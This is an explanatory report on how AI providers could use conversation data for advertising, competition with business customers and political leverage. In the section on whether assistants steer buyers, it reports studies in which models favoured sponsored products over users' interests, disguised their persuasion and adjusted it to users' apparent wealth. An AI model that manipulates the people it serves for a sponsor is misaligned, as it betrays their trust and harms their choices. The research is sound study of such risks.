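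OpenAI's announcement restricts where advertisements may appear, so it keeps a pharmacy's advertisement out of a conversation about an illness. It doesn't address whether that conversation could help select an advertisement in a later chat about travel. Meta's rule is broader, because it excludes sensitive conversations from the choice of advertisements anywhere. But ChatGPT at least shows advertisements next to the conversation, while Meta's appear on Facebook and Instagram, where a user may not connect them with something she told a chatbot last week.

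Both rules depend on software that can recognize a sensitive topic. If the woman writes that she has slept badly since her new manager arrived, she is talking about work and her health, perhaps her mental health. A classifier that files the message under work would make it available for advertising.

### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked on how OpenAI builds and prices its models, resigned as the advertising test began and explained her reasons in a New York Times essay on February 11, 2026. She wrote that users have created an unprecedented "archive of human candor", partly because they believed they were talking to something with no hidden agenda. They have told ChatGPT about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God. She warned that advertising built on this archive could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or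 prevent.

Hitzig worried that advertising income would give OpenAI a financial reason to abandon its principles later, though she expected its first advertisements to follow them. She doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself, and she accepts that AI is expensive to run. Her precedent was Facebook, which in its early years promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then dropped or weakened those commitments as its advertising business grew.

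Hitzig proposed three alternatives. Businesses that use AI to replace valuable labor could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else, much as US telephone companies pay into a fund for service in rural areas and poor households. A company that does sell advertising could accept binding independent oversight that gives user representatives real power over how it uses their data. Or users' data could belong to a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for them. Her example was MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative whose members decide which researchers may use their health data. None of these would require free users to give up ChatGPT, which matters because OpenAI defends advertising mainly as a way to pay for their access.

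Most of OpenAI's commitments predate the essay, but they address the same worry. Its central commitment is that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which the company says it optimizes for helpfulness to the user. It also promises to label advertisements and keep them visually separate, to keep conversations private from advertisers, and to give users control over personalization. In March it reported that the pilot had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the advertisements. Those figures would reveal influence only if it annoyed people, so they cannot rule out influence that people failed to notice.

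OpenAI has since extended advertising to people who aren't logged in, begun to accept purchase data and tested Sponsored Agents. PPC Land saw the new privacy policy as the kind of step Hitzig had predicted. But none of these changes breaks a published promise, and there is no public evidence that an advertiser has altered one of ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig's argument is about incentives, which have grown along with the revenue.

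### Whether assistants steer buyers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* shows why the promise about answers matters. In a book-buying experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro secretly marked a fifth of the e-books as sponsored and had 2,012 people each choose a book. When a chatbot displayed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored one, not significantly more than with a search engine. The share reached 61% only when the researchers told the model to promote the sponsored books.

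OpenAI's stated design, which places a labeled advertisement beside an independent answer, is more like the neutral display than the promotion. If the company keeps to it, advertisers can reach users at a well-chosen moment but can't use the model to persuade them. If it ever let sponsors influence the answers, labels might not help much. In another version of the experiment, 55.5% of participants still chose a sponsored book despite a warning and a "Sponsored" label. This result is also a reason to watch Sponsored Agents, which are openly commercial but use a model that can generate arguments.

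The models' methods would be hard for a user to spot. The models nearly always praised the sponsored books, but people chose a sponsored book more often when the model added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Only 22.3% of the people in the main persuasion group noticed any bias. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but only 14.6% noticed any bias. The prize was a cheap book, so people may be more careful with a larger decision, such as choosing a mortgage.

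Models will also favor a sponsor over the user when an operator only suggests it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated a travel company whose instructions encouraged the model to prefer certain airlines. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one for just over half the price. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it in 28% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 83%.

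The models' advice also depended on what they knew about the user. On average, they recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 74% and 27%. The models had only a few clues about each customer's job and circumstances, much less than a provider has in its memory of a regular user. These results mean that a model can vary how much it favors the sponsor based on what it infers about the user, though some people will find it fair that poorer customers got the cheaper flight more often.

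*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models and found that adding a user instruction of about thirty tokens (some twenty words) removed the preference for sponsored products in all of them. The instruction did not solve the problem for harmful products. Users also have to suspect a bias before they try to counter it, and most of the book buyers did not suspect one.

These experiments show what models do when told to sell, and real conversations could show whether assistants already do it. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell* (November 2026), Tannenbaum searched 12,178 English conversations with OpenAI's models that another system had labeled as commercial. In 279, the user appeared to be asking what to buy. About 23% of the first replies to those users contained a recommendation phrase, and none contained a phrase that pushes a sale forward, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo".

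Those conversations ended in July 2025, before ChatGPT had advertisements, so they can't show whether advertising has changed its answers, but they are a useful baseline for a later comparison. A set of GPT-5.4 answers recorded in 2026 comes from prompts that a marketing firm tracked for its customers, not from real shoppers. In that set, sales phrases appeared in about 10% of answers to prompts that mentioned buying or booking, and in none of the answers to requests for only a recommendation.

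Word-matching would also miss the subtler methods in the book experiment, since a caveat about a rival product contains no sales phrase. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and compare how it describes sponsors and their competitors. Outsiders could try this, but the paid and free plans may run different models, which could also affect the answers. OpenAI could avoid that problem by withholding advertisements from a random group of free users.

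Tannenbaum also ran a small pilot in which a model was given the same five product choices twice, once as a general assistant and once as a sales representative. The sales version proposed a next step in all five cases, and the assistant did so in two. Each version clearly picked the right product in only three cases. In one case, the buyer said they might outgrow an office after six months, but the sales version recommended a 24-month contract.

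Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to Javo, an AI sales agent, so it has an interest in the conclusion that ordinary chatbots can't sell. Javo's developers trained it on 4.6 million commercial conversations and, in a separate company study, tested it on 100 websites, with visitors assigned at random. Among visitors who engaged with it, Javo made 21.6% more sales than a leading general model with the same tools. If outsiders can reproduce that result, it will be good evidence that training on many people's conversations helps an AI sell to someone new, even without a profile of that person.

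### Other companies on the page

A provider that promises not to sell conversations may still pass them to other companies through ordinary website software. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) opened accounts on 20 popular chatbot sites in April, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each, and recorded what the browser sent and where. On 17 of the sites, the browser sent information to at least one outside company.

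Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from users' questions and the chatbots' answers to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets a site's owner replay what visitors did. Clarity copies what is on the screen, which on a chatbot site is the conversation. All three companies' privacy policies name some outside recipients but not Clarity.

A more common leak was a web address or code identifying a particular conversation, which fifteen sites sent to outside companies. This identifier doesn't contain the conversation's text, but the recipient can use it to recognize the conversation later, and on some sites a link may open it. Page titles can reveal more. Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, put the user's words in the title, which reached Google's advertising system. Claude's site sent a title with a keyword from the question to Intercom, which supplies its customer-support window.

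Gemini and Meta AI contacted no outside companies, but Google and Meta have advertising and measurement businesses of their own. Gemini sent its page titles to Google Analytics, which counts as internal sharing only because Google owns both. A measure of third-party sharing will therefore tend to make the companies best able to use the data themselves look better than they are.

Jazlan and colleagues tested one question per site in Chrome, without any tracking protection, and could see what companies received but not what they did with it. Most of the leaks seem to come from default settings that nobody had changed for a site full of private conversations. Providers could fix them by masking the text in replay tools and keeping users' words out of page titles. Users can already protect themselves partly by using a private or temporary mode on the sites that offer one. The team found no conversation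 content or identity going to any outside company in these modes, although providers' notices mostly describe them in terms of storage and training, not as protection against tracking.

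## Competing with business customers whose work the provider can see

Businesses also share their reasoning with AI providers, including how they set prices, what their experts check, and which products they are planning. The large providers sell finished products as well as access to models, so a business may be explaining its work to a future competitor.

Suppose a startup called Leasehound reviews leases for small shops. It sends each lease to a provider's model through the API, with instructions its lawyers have spent two years refining. When the model gets something wrong, Leasehound sends the lawyers' corrections too. If the provider decided to sell lease reviews itself, it could have four advantages.

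| Advantage | What the provider might do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing demand | Notice that Leasehound's usage has tripled, and enter the market | Billing records |
| Learning how the work is done | Copy the list of clauses that Leasehound's lawyers check | The text of the instructions and corrections |
| Improving the model | Train on the leases and corrections, which helps Leasehound's rivals too | The same text, used for training |
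| Cutting off access | Close Leasehound's account | Control of the model |

A provider could close Leasehound's account without reading anything Leasehound had sent it, so only the other three advantages come from knowledge. Privacy terms protect against some of these better than others. Zero data retention would keep Leasehound's instructions out of the provider's logs, but the provider could still tell from the rising monthly bills that Leasehound's usage was growing.

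### What providers already learn about businesses

OpenAI has shown that it can learn a lot about demand without any employee reading a customer's messages. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organizations, six months after each began using ChatGPT Enterprise. Software matched users to their job titles and, for 973 of the organizations, sorted messages by task. Early-career staff sent many more messages than senior staff, and marketing staff sent more than executives. The most common tasks were writing, communication and pulling information together, but people also used ChatGPT for legal, financial and planning work.

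Another part of the study linked usage at 417 US public companies to their financial data. The researchers used only a random sample of OpenAI's public-company customers, to limit what they disclosed about OpenAI's business. OpenAI evidently wants to keep some facts about its customers as a group from competitors.

In *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, Chavez (2026) argues that this is the real danger. He thinks OpenAI as a company learns from its business customers even if its models don't. Chavez runs a company that sells privacy software. He also describes the 17 million messages as matched to financial results, which mistakenly treats two separate samples as one. The published study doesn't show how any named company works. But OpenAI could do a narrower analysis for itself, such as listing the tasks that legal departments have recently started giving ChatGPT, and use it to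 choose its next product.

Providers also learn about customers in person, through "forward-deployed engineers" who help a business fit AI into its work and come to understand in detail how it operates. Semafor observed in July 2026 that this looks a lot like reconnaissance to a suspicious customer. Consultants have long learned about their clients in the same way, but most don't sell a model that could do the client's work.

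### Replacement through knowledge acquisition

*Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026), by two Stanford law students, gives the fullest version of the argument. The title is their term for a provider taking information from a business customer's use of AI and developing products that compete with the customer.

For their argument to hold, the information must first be good enough to help the provider compete. They consider software, law and finance most exposed, because employees there may type the product itself into the model, such as code, a legal strategy or an investment analysis. If many employees of one firm use the same model, the provider could also combine what they type and learn more about the firm than any one of them knows.

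Competing with customers also requires an incentive. Investors have valued AI companies so highly that only rapid growth could justify the price, and Dinneen and Vagle expect providers to look for that growth in their customers' markets. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) similarly argues that if competing models become nearly interchangeable, selling access to them will earn little and the profit will be in applications. In March 2026, Brookings put OpenAI's annual revenue at around $20 billion and its planned spending at $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years.

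Some customers will agree to share this information with a provider, perhaps in return for payment or a specialized model. Anthropic already has an opt-in Development Partner Program. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, businesses that join let the company train models on what they submit.

A provider could openly require an unwilling customer to share data as a condition of access, but this works only if the customer can't do without the model. Dinneen and Vagle point to Anthropic's retention rule for Fable 5 as an example. Anthropic says it doesn't train on the logs, but the episode showed that a provider with a very good model can change its terms on retention. A provider could also covertly break its contract or exploit a gap in it, and the customer would probably never find out, because only the provider knows what goes into its models.

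Retention matters because released models currently don't change as people use them. To learn from Leasehound's corrections, a provider would have to store them until it trained the next version. Continual learning, a method still in development, would let a model update during use. The provider could then learn from the corrections and delete them immediately, so a promise not to store them would no longer prevent it from learning. A promise not to train on them would probably still prevent this, as Dinneen and Vagle accept, because updating a model is a form of training.

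The last step is a feedback loop. Customers' information improves the provider's models and widens their lead over the alternatives, so customers become more dependent and have to accept worse terms.

Dinneen and Vagle acknowledge that it is "unclear whether or to what extent" any provider is doing this. They note that new ChatGPT features have displaced startups, but a company can copy a popular product without reading its maker's prompts. Their argument therefore rests on providers' incentive and opportunity. A customer's main protection is its contract with the provider.

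### Whether a summary counts as customer content

In its May 2025 Services Agreement, OpenAI promises not to use customer content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. Dinneen and Vagle quoted the same wording in August 2026. OpenAI's promise in its *Business Terms* (2023) had no exception for customers who agree. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". Both companies define customer content as the inputs a customer submits and the outputs the model returns.

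Dinneen and Vagle find gaps in this wording. Neither contract specifies, for example, whether a provider may use customer content to write tests for its models or to decide which model should handle a request. The definitions also cover only inputs and outputs. Suppose software like Clio read Leasehound's traffic and reported that lease reviewers often check for uncapped rent increases. Leasehound neither submitted that sentence nor received it as an answer from the model, so Anthropic could argue that it isn't customer content.

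Their analysis leaves out other clauses that narrow this gap. Both contracts treat customer content as confidential information, which the provider may use only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the contract. Even if the summary isn't customer content, the software had to use Leasehound's content to write it. A provider could justify that use if it was looking for misuse, which both contracts let it police, but it would have much more trouble doing so if the summary was written to help it design a rival product.

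Dinneen and Vagle also recommend that contracts list what a provider may do with the data instead of what it may not. OpenAI's agreement already does this. The sentence before the one they quote allows OpenAI to use customer content only as necessary to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse.

OpenAI's research makes the position less clear. The company analyzed business customers' messages for its report *The State of Enterprise AI* (2025) and for the study by Chatterji and colleagues, and a published study of workplace habits doesn't obviously serve any of those four purposes. OpenAI may not consider de-identified totals to be customer content, or it may rely on another document that the agreement incorporates. Chavez says the contract lets OpenAI use such totals to improve its products and add features, but the clause on customer content doesn't include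 that permission. A business that objects to this use would be safer with a contract that explicitly rules it out.

Usage records raise a similar problem. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers on Google's cloud separated "usage data", such as how much a customer used the service, from customer content. For safety purposes, Anthropic may now keep and review its most capable models' inputs and outputs, along with "other data" about a customer's use of them.

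### What a broken promise would cost

Suppose Leasehound pays the provider $300,000 a year, and its methods would be worth $5 million to the provider. Anthropic's terms limit damages to the fees paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits. If Leasehound had a one in ten chance of discovering a breach, the provider's expected damages would be $30,000.

OpenAI's agreement has a similar limit on liability but lifts it for gross negligence and willful misconduct, which would include deliberately copying a customer's methods. Anthropic's has no such exception, but its limit applies only as far as the law allows, and courts often refuse to let a company limit its liability for deliberate wrongdoing. Either provider would also risk a court order and the loss of other customers who heard about the breach. For a company with many thousands of business customers, that lost business could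 easily exceed any damages.

Providers can change these promises. Anthropic can revise its terms with 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. OpenAI's updates generally don't apply to orders a customer has already signed, but terms for a newly launched service take effect when the customer first uses it. A business that wants the newest model may therefore have to accept new terms. Dinneen and Vagle expect the open route to work this way.

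### Trade secrets and antitrust

Information is a trade secret in US law if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Sending it to a provider that has no duty of confidentiality could destroy that status, but the standard OpenAI and Anthropic contracts both impose such a duty. Leasehound would also have to identify the particular secret the provider took, which is a bigger difficulty. Its list of clauses might qualify, but much of what a provider could learn from a customer is more diffuse, such as the habits visible across a million prompts, and Dinneen and Vagle doubt that the law would protect it.

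Even if Leasehound won, there might be no good remedy. A court can order a company to delete a file, but removing one customer's know-how from a trained model is far harder. A judge is unlikely to order the provider to destroy the whole model, and would more plausibly order it to pay a royalty.

US antitrust law is poorly suited to this problem because it protects competition rather than individual competitors. A dominant provider that demands Leasehound's data in exchange for access is exploiting a customer, but the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, prohibits shutting out rivals, as in *United States v. Google*. If the provider later sells lease reviews, shops have one more product to choose from, which courts will usually see as more competition. Leasehound would have a case only if the provider were close to monopolizing lease reviews too.

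### Amazon and its sellers

European law can treat exploitation itself as an offense, and the EU has dealt with a similar complaint. Amazon sells its own products on the marketplace it runs for independent sellers. In April 2020, Dana Mattioli reported in the Wall Street Journal that Amazon employees had looked up the sales of individual sellers' products while developing Amazon's own versions. One of the sellers' products was a car-trunk organizer from a small company called Fortem. Amazon said such searches would break its rules and opened an internal investigation.

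The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had begun its own investigation in 2019. It provisionally concluded that Amazon fed sellers' private figures, such as orders, revenue and visits to their listings, into the systems its retail business used to make decisions. In December 2022 the Commission accepted Amazon's commitment to stop using such data to compete with sellers. Amazon paid no fine, and the Commission never formally ruled that the company had broken the law.

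This is the best-documented example of the conduct Dinneen and Vagle fear, although it mostly involved the first of the four advantages. Sales figures show that people want a trunk organizer, and any suitable factory can make one. An AI provider usually sees less of its customers' sales but may see how they develop their products.

The EU's Digital Markets Act bans the largest platforms from using business users' private data to compete against those users. The ban covers aggregated data and data inferred from what those businesses do, so a similar rule for AI providers would settle whether a summary of customers' data counts. But Dinneen and Vagle point out that the act doesn't list AI services among those it regulates. They also warn that European cases take years and that companies often follow voluntary commitments only in part.

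### Cursor, Windsurf and Claude Code

AI providers already compete with their customers in coding. Cursor, a program for writing software with AI, relied largely on Anthropic's Claude models. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, a direct competitor to Cursor. By early 2026 Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70% of the market, in roughly equal shares, according to figures Brookings cites from the research firm CB Insights.

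Anthropic's decision may well have reflected what it knew about demand, since it could see how much of its traffic was code and how fast Cursor's bills were rising. But Cursor's popularity was also public, and Anthropic's many programmers could say what they wanted from such a tool. Showing that Anthropic used the second or third advantage would require evidence that it had studied Cursor's prompts or trained on its traffic. Brookings presents no such evidence, and Claude Code's success doesn't show that Anthropic did either.

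A provider's ability to cut off a customer's access gives it a different kind of power. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf, another coding startup that used Claude, and in June Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic didn't need private knowledge to do this, because the talks had been in the news.

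Anthropic also cut off OpenAI in August 2025, saying OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its release. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. Anthropic may have found out about these uses by examining how the accounts behaved. If so, that knowledge helped it decide whom to exclude, but excluding them depended on its control of the model.

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service". OpenAI's agreement is narrower and forbids them to use its models' output to develop competing AI models. The broader wording gives Anthropic more power as it adds products. In February 2026 it released tools for legal and financial work, so a legal software company that wasn't a competitor when it signed up may be one now. Brookings notes that refusing to deal with a competitor isn't necessarily illegal in the United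 States, even for a monopolist. It proposes a rule against unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. That rule would have helped Windsurf, but it wouldn't stop a provider from learning from a customer it continued to serve.

### OpenAI and the mathematicians

A dispute in September 2026 came closer to an allegation that a provider had used customers' work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent most of a year studying equations that describe fluid flow, using tools that included OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. On September 8, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the same kind of equations. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that Buckmaster had publicly raised concerns that his private Codex material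 could have played a role in the solution.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started work on September 1 after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, of which Navier–Stokes is one. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the solution within four days. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor the agents had seen the pair's unpublished work. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

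The company soon went further, telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Chavez writes that OpenAI confirmed this on September 10 after an internal review. Outsiders can't check the review, but OpenAI's proofs differ significantly from the pair's work, which also suggests that the company didn't copy it.

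Knowing what others were working on mattered in this case, but OpenAI learned it from a rumor. A provider could find similar tips in its logs at any time, and it has far more computing power than most of its customers to act on them.

The dispute also drew attention to what OpenAI does with usage data. According to 李's *AI数据隐私担忧升温*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that the company uses some metadata, or data about how people use its products, to improve its models, including the one that solved Navier–Stokes. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI does gain some of the third advantage from usage data. The summary doesn't specify what the metadata includes or whether any of it came from business customers, who worry that "de-identified" records could still show how their employees work.

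### Reasons a provider might leave its customers alone

Both companies say they don't train on business customers' content by default. Asked in June 2026 why anyone should trust Anthropic not to steal their business, its head of healthcare, Syed Mohiuddin, called it a fair question and answered that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor", according to Semafor. He was right about Cursor's market share, but a company can survive even after a supplier copies some of its methods.

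Some of the most vocal accusers also have products to sell. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warning that businesses "pay for intelligence twice", once with money and again with the knowledge they reveal. Microsoft has been trying to win over OpenAI's business customers and has offered at least one of them a system that runs entirely on private servers.

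Another reply is that the most valuable knowledge may never reach the provider because it is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't fully explain it or never need to write it down. Leasehound's lawyers may know which landlords will give way on a rent increase if the tenant waits a week. They act on this without telling the model, so a provider that copied all their prompts would still produce a worse service. The reply is weaker where the product is text, as software is. It also doesn't apply to forward-deployed engineers, who can watch the lawyers work and ask them why they are waiting.

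A provider may also earn more from its customers than it could by competing with them. Suppose it makes $1 million a year in profit from each of 200 law firms. If it opened a law practice that earned $30 million a year, and 40 of those firms left in protest, it would lose $10 million a year overall. If only ten left because the others had no good alternative, it would gain $20 million.

At present many business customers can switch providers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had almost 90% of the business market at the end of 2025, according to an analysis by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Brookings cites, but their models had similar abilities, so a customer that lost access to one could move to another. However, all three restrict competing uses, and each might enter a customer's market. A business can avoid all three by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Martin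 Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, told an interviewer that there was an "80% chance" that a startup pitching to his firm used a Chinese open-weight model.

Running a model privately requires more technical skill, and the best open-weight models are still some months behind the leading providers' models. Rob Gregory, who heads information security at the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that businesses are "trading control for responsibility".

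Large customers have started to divide their work by sensitivity. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears* reported that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton were demanding new guarantees or using Anthropic's models less. The summary by 李 adds that Nvidia uses Fable for less sensitive tasks, such as work on open-source software, and its own Nemotron models to monitor its supply chain. The drug company Novo Nordisk lets employees use Claude for public and general material but forbids them to enter proprietary data. In September Anthropic began letting approved customers store the Fable logs on their own servers, though it can withdraw that option. This concession suggests that competition still limits what a provider can demand, at least from customers this large, but a startup like Leasehound has much less bargaining power.

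### A hypothetical trade on layoffs

A provider could also profit from a customer's plans without entering its market. Suppose a publicly traded manufacturer uses the provider's business service, and one week its personnel and legal staff ask far more questions than usual about severance pay, notice periods and how to announce job cuts. The provider's software flags the change. The provider concludes that layoffs are coming and trades the manufacturer's shares before the public finds out.

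The provider would almost certainly break its contract. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms, the employees' questions are confidential information, and buying shares is not part of providing the service.

A provider that trades on a customer's confidential information might also commit securities fraud. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the US Supreme Court held that someone who secretly trades on confidential information, in breach of a duty to its source, can be guilty of insider trading. A rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognizes such a duty when a person has agreed to keep information confidential. In *SEC v. Cuban* (2009), a federal judge in Texas thought that a promise of secrecy was not enough without a promise not to use the information. An appeals court set that decision aside without settling the point. The provider would be in a weak position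 on either view, because the standard contracts restrict both how it may use the information and whom it may tell. Prosecutors would still have to show that the information was important to investors and not yet public.

If the employees asked the same questions from personal accounts, the provider would have no contract with the manufacturer. The employees might be breaching their duty to their employer, but it is less clear what the provider would owe the manufacturer. The provider's obligations would come mainly from its consumer terms and privacy law, which protect the employees, not the manufacturer.

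The case is harder still if the provider uses only a pattern across many customers. Suppose questions about severance rise across the whole car industry, and the provider bets against an index of car makers without examining any one company. Investors already buy aggregated data on card payments and phone locations to make similar predictions. If the data came from business accounts, each car maker could argue that the provider had used its confidential questions to produce the total. The provider would reply that the total revealed nothing about any of them. This is the same dispute as the one over Leasehound's summary, except that the provider has a more obvious way to make money from the data.

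## Political leverage over officials, voters and public debate

AI providers want things from governments, including permission to build data centers, public contracts, and rules that don't delay their products. To get them, providers could use what they know about users to find out what officials are considering, notice voters' doubts before polls show them, expose people who obstruct them, or control what everyone else learns about how people use AI.

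| Form of leverage | What the provider must know | Must it identify anyone? | How it would gain | How it might be caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what officials are considering | The options, drafts and doubts in an official's conversations | Yes, or at least the office | It lobbies on the right point before a proposal is public | An employee talks, or someone checks who opened the logs |
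| Knowing voters' doubts early | How often a doubt comes up, and roughly where | No | It adapts its campaign, or an ally's, before opponents react | Mainly through an insider, since the result looks like good polling |
| Being able to expose individuals | One damaging fact about a person | Yes | It silences a critic or makes an official cautious | The victim of a threat can report it |
| Controlling the evidence about AI use | The full range of use, including what to leave out | No | Lawmakers argue from figures that favor it | Independent data show something different |

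Leverage over officials and critics depends on individual profiles, while the other two forms need only population patterns.

### Ministers who think aloud

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot, LeChat, for a second opinion. He wanted to know what others had done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite". Critics replied that Swedes had elected him and not ChatGPT. His press secretary, Tom Samuelsson, said that nothing security-sensitive ended up there and that it was more of a sounding board, according to Min's *Sweden’s prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?*

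That reply deals with state secrets, but officials who use AI as a sounding board can reveal their plans without sharing any. If a prime minister asked how other countries had taxed data centers and what had gone wrong, the provider would learn that he was considering a tax, perhaps before his own party did.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the model unsorted ideas and asks it to organize them and add two or three more. Then he thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times. A log of those rounds would be much like the four versions of the resignation letter, except that his decisions affect the company that holds the log. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic has looked at such a log.

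The research group AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts under Germany's freedom of information law. The ministry answered that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (April 2026, led by Oliver Marsh) reports a similar answer about the research minister, Dorothee Bär, and says the Chancellery's answer was overdue. In the UK, New Scientist obtained seven questions that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had put to ChatGPT, including which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government then rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

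A provider can therefore hold a fuller record of a minister's thinking than the press or parliament can get. In April 2025, for example, observers noticed that new US tariffs matched a simple formula that several chatbots suggest for fixing trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch concedes that nobody can prove a chatbot was the source. If one was, its provider could probably find the conversation.

AlgorithmWatch is mainly concerned with how chatbots' answers affect policy. Some guidance for officials recommends adding context to a prompt, such as which minister a briefing is for. In the group's small tests, changing the named politician from one German party to another sometimes reversed which policy the model rated as best supported by evidence. That context also helps a provider work out whose briefing it is, even when a junior official types the prompt.

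More of this work is moving onto commercial systems. The UK government's own chatbot, Redbox, had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, but by October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become free to many departments. The Ministry of Justice has arranged ChatGPT Enterprise for 2,500 civil servants. In the same week as the Swedish controversy, OpenAI offered the whole US federal workforce a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. The low price doesn't imply an interest in the logs, because a government that gets used to a product may pay full price later.

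Business contracts like these restrict what a provider may do with officials' messages, but a minister who uses a personal account is covered only by the consumer terms. Governments can also build on open models, which they could run on their own machines. Switzerland's GovGPT, for instance, uses Meta's Llama.

A provider that read a minister's conversations could use them without leaving much trace. Suppose he is drafting a law that would make AI companies liable for their models' mistakes, and the company can tell from his chats that he would accept a two-year delay if small businesses asked for one. The company could encourage a small-business association to ask, and the minister would see the result as a lucky compromise. OpenAI records each time an employee opens a consumer chat, so an inquiry might find the evidence, but someone would first have to suspect misuse.

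Providers can already recognize some government users. Google has published some details of how the governments of Iran, China, Russia and North Korea used Gemini, according to Wikipedia's *Large language models in government*. This shows that a provider can link conversations to a state and decide what to tell the public about them. However, openly exposing hostile states is very different from lobbying a minister by using doubts he revealed to a chatbot.

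### What voters ask between polls

AI companies have good reason to track opposition to data centers. The polling project Heatmap Pro asked registered US voters the same question four times in a year. The share who said they would oppose a data center near their home rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February 2026, 70% in May and 75% in August, according to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026). More than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned data centers.

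The largest rise, 19 points, came between the February and May polls. During those three months, a provider could have sorted users' questions about data centers by concern, such as electricity bills, water or noise. It would have needed to know only the general area each question came from. A company with that information could have offered towns cheaper power before its opponents organized around bills. Nothing suggests that any provider did this.

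AI providers' tools are fast enough for political use. For its published research on AI and the economy, Anthropic (2026) now samples Claude conversations often enough to show usage patterns by the hour. A provider can also ask people directly. In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by Claude about their hopes and concerns for AI, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. They knew what the interview was for, and the company published the results, but few political parties could question that many people in a week.

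Much of this advantage disappears if the company can buy a poll. Heatmap's May survey was late only because Heatmap chose to wait three months, and a provider worried about data centers could pay for a survey every week.

Chat logs may also be a poor early warning. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 73,852 people in the United States agreed to share between July 2025 and June 2026. In that data, the proportion of conversations about politics follows the news. A sudden rise in questions about a candidate may therefore reflect a television appearance, and a provider would have to read the questions closely to tell curiosity from doubt. As Zu found, few conversations are political.

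If a provider did spot a real doubt, its chatbot could respond to it in the same conversation. A writer for Tech Policy Press found that chatbots offered advice on which candidates to watch after he gave them minimal information. Giving the findings to a federal candidate could be illegal in the United States, where companies may not contribute to federal campaigns and a gift of polling data can count as a contribution. The provider could still use the findings in its own campaign over a local ballot measure.

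### Exposing a person

A provider needs only a name and one damaging fact to expose someone, and consumer logs contain plenty of both. Open blackmail would be foolish because the victim could take the threat to the police or a newspaper, and a single proven case could drive away many of the company's customers. An anonymous leak would be safer and harder to trace.

Social media offers a precedent for using customer data against critics. In October 2022, Forbes reported that a team at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, planned to track particular Americans through the app. TikTok disputed the story, but two months later ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to look for contacts between journalists and staff suspected of leaking. The employees relied only on location clues from IP addresses. A journalist who asks a chatbot to help organize her notes might give the provider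 her source's name.

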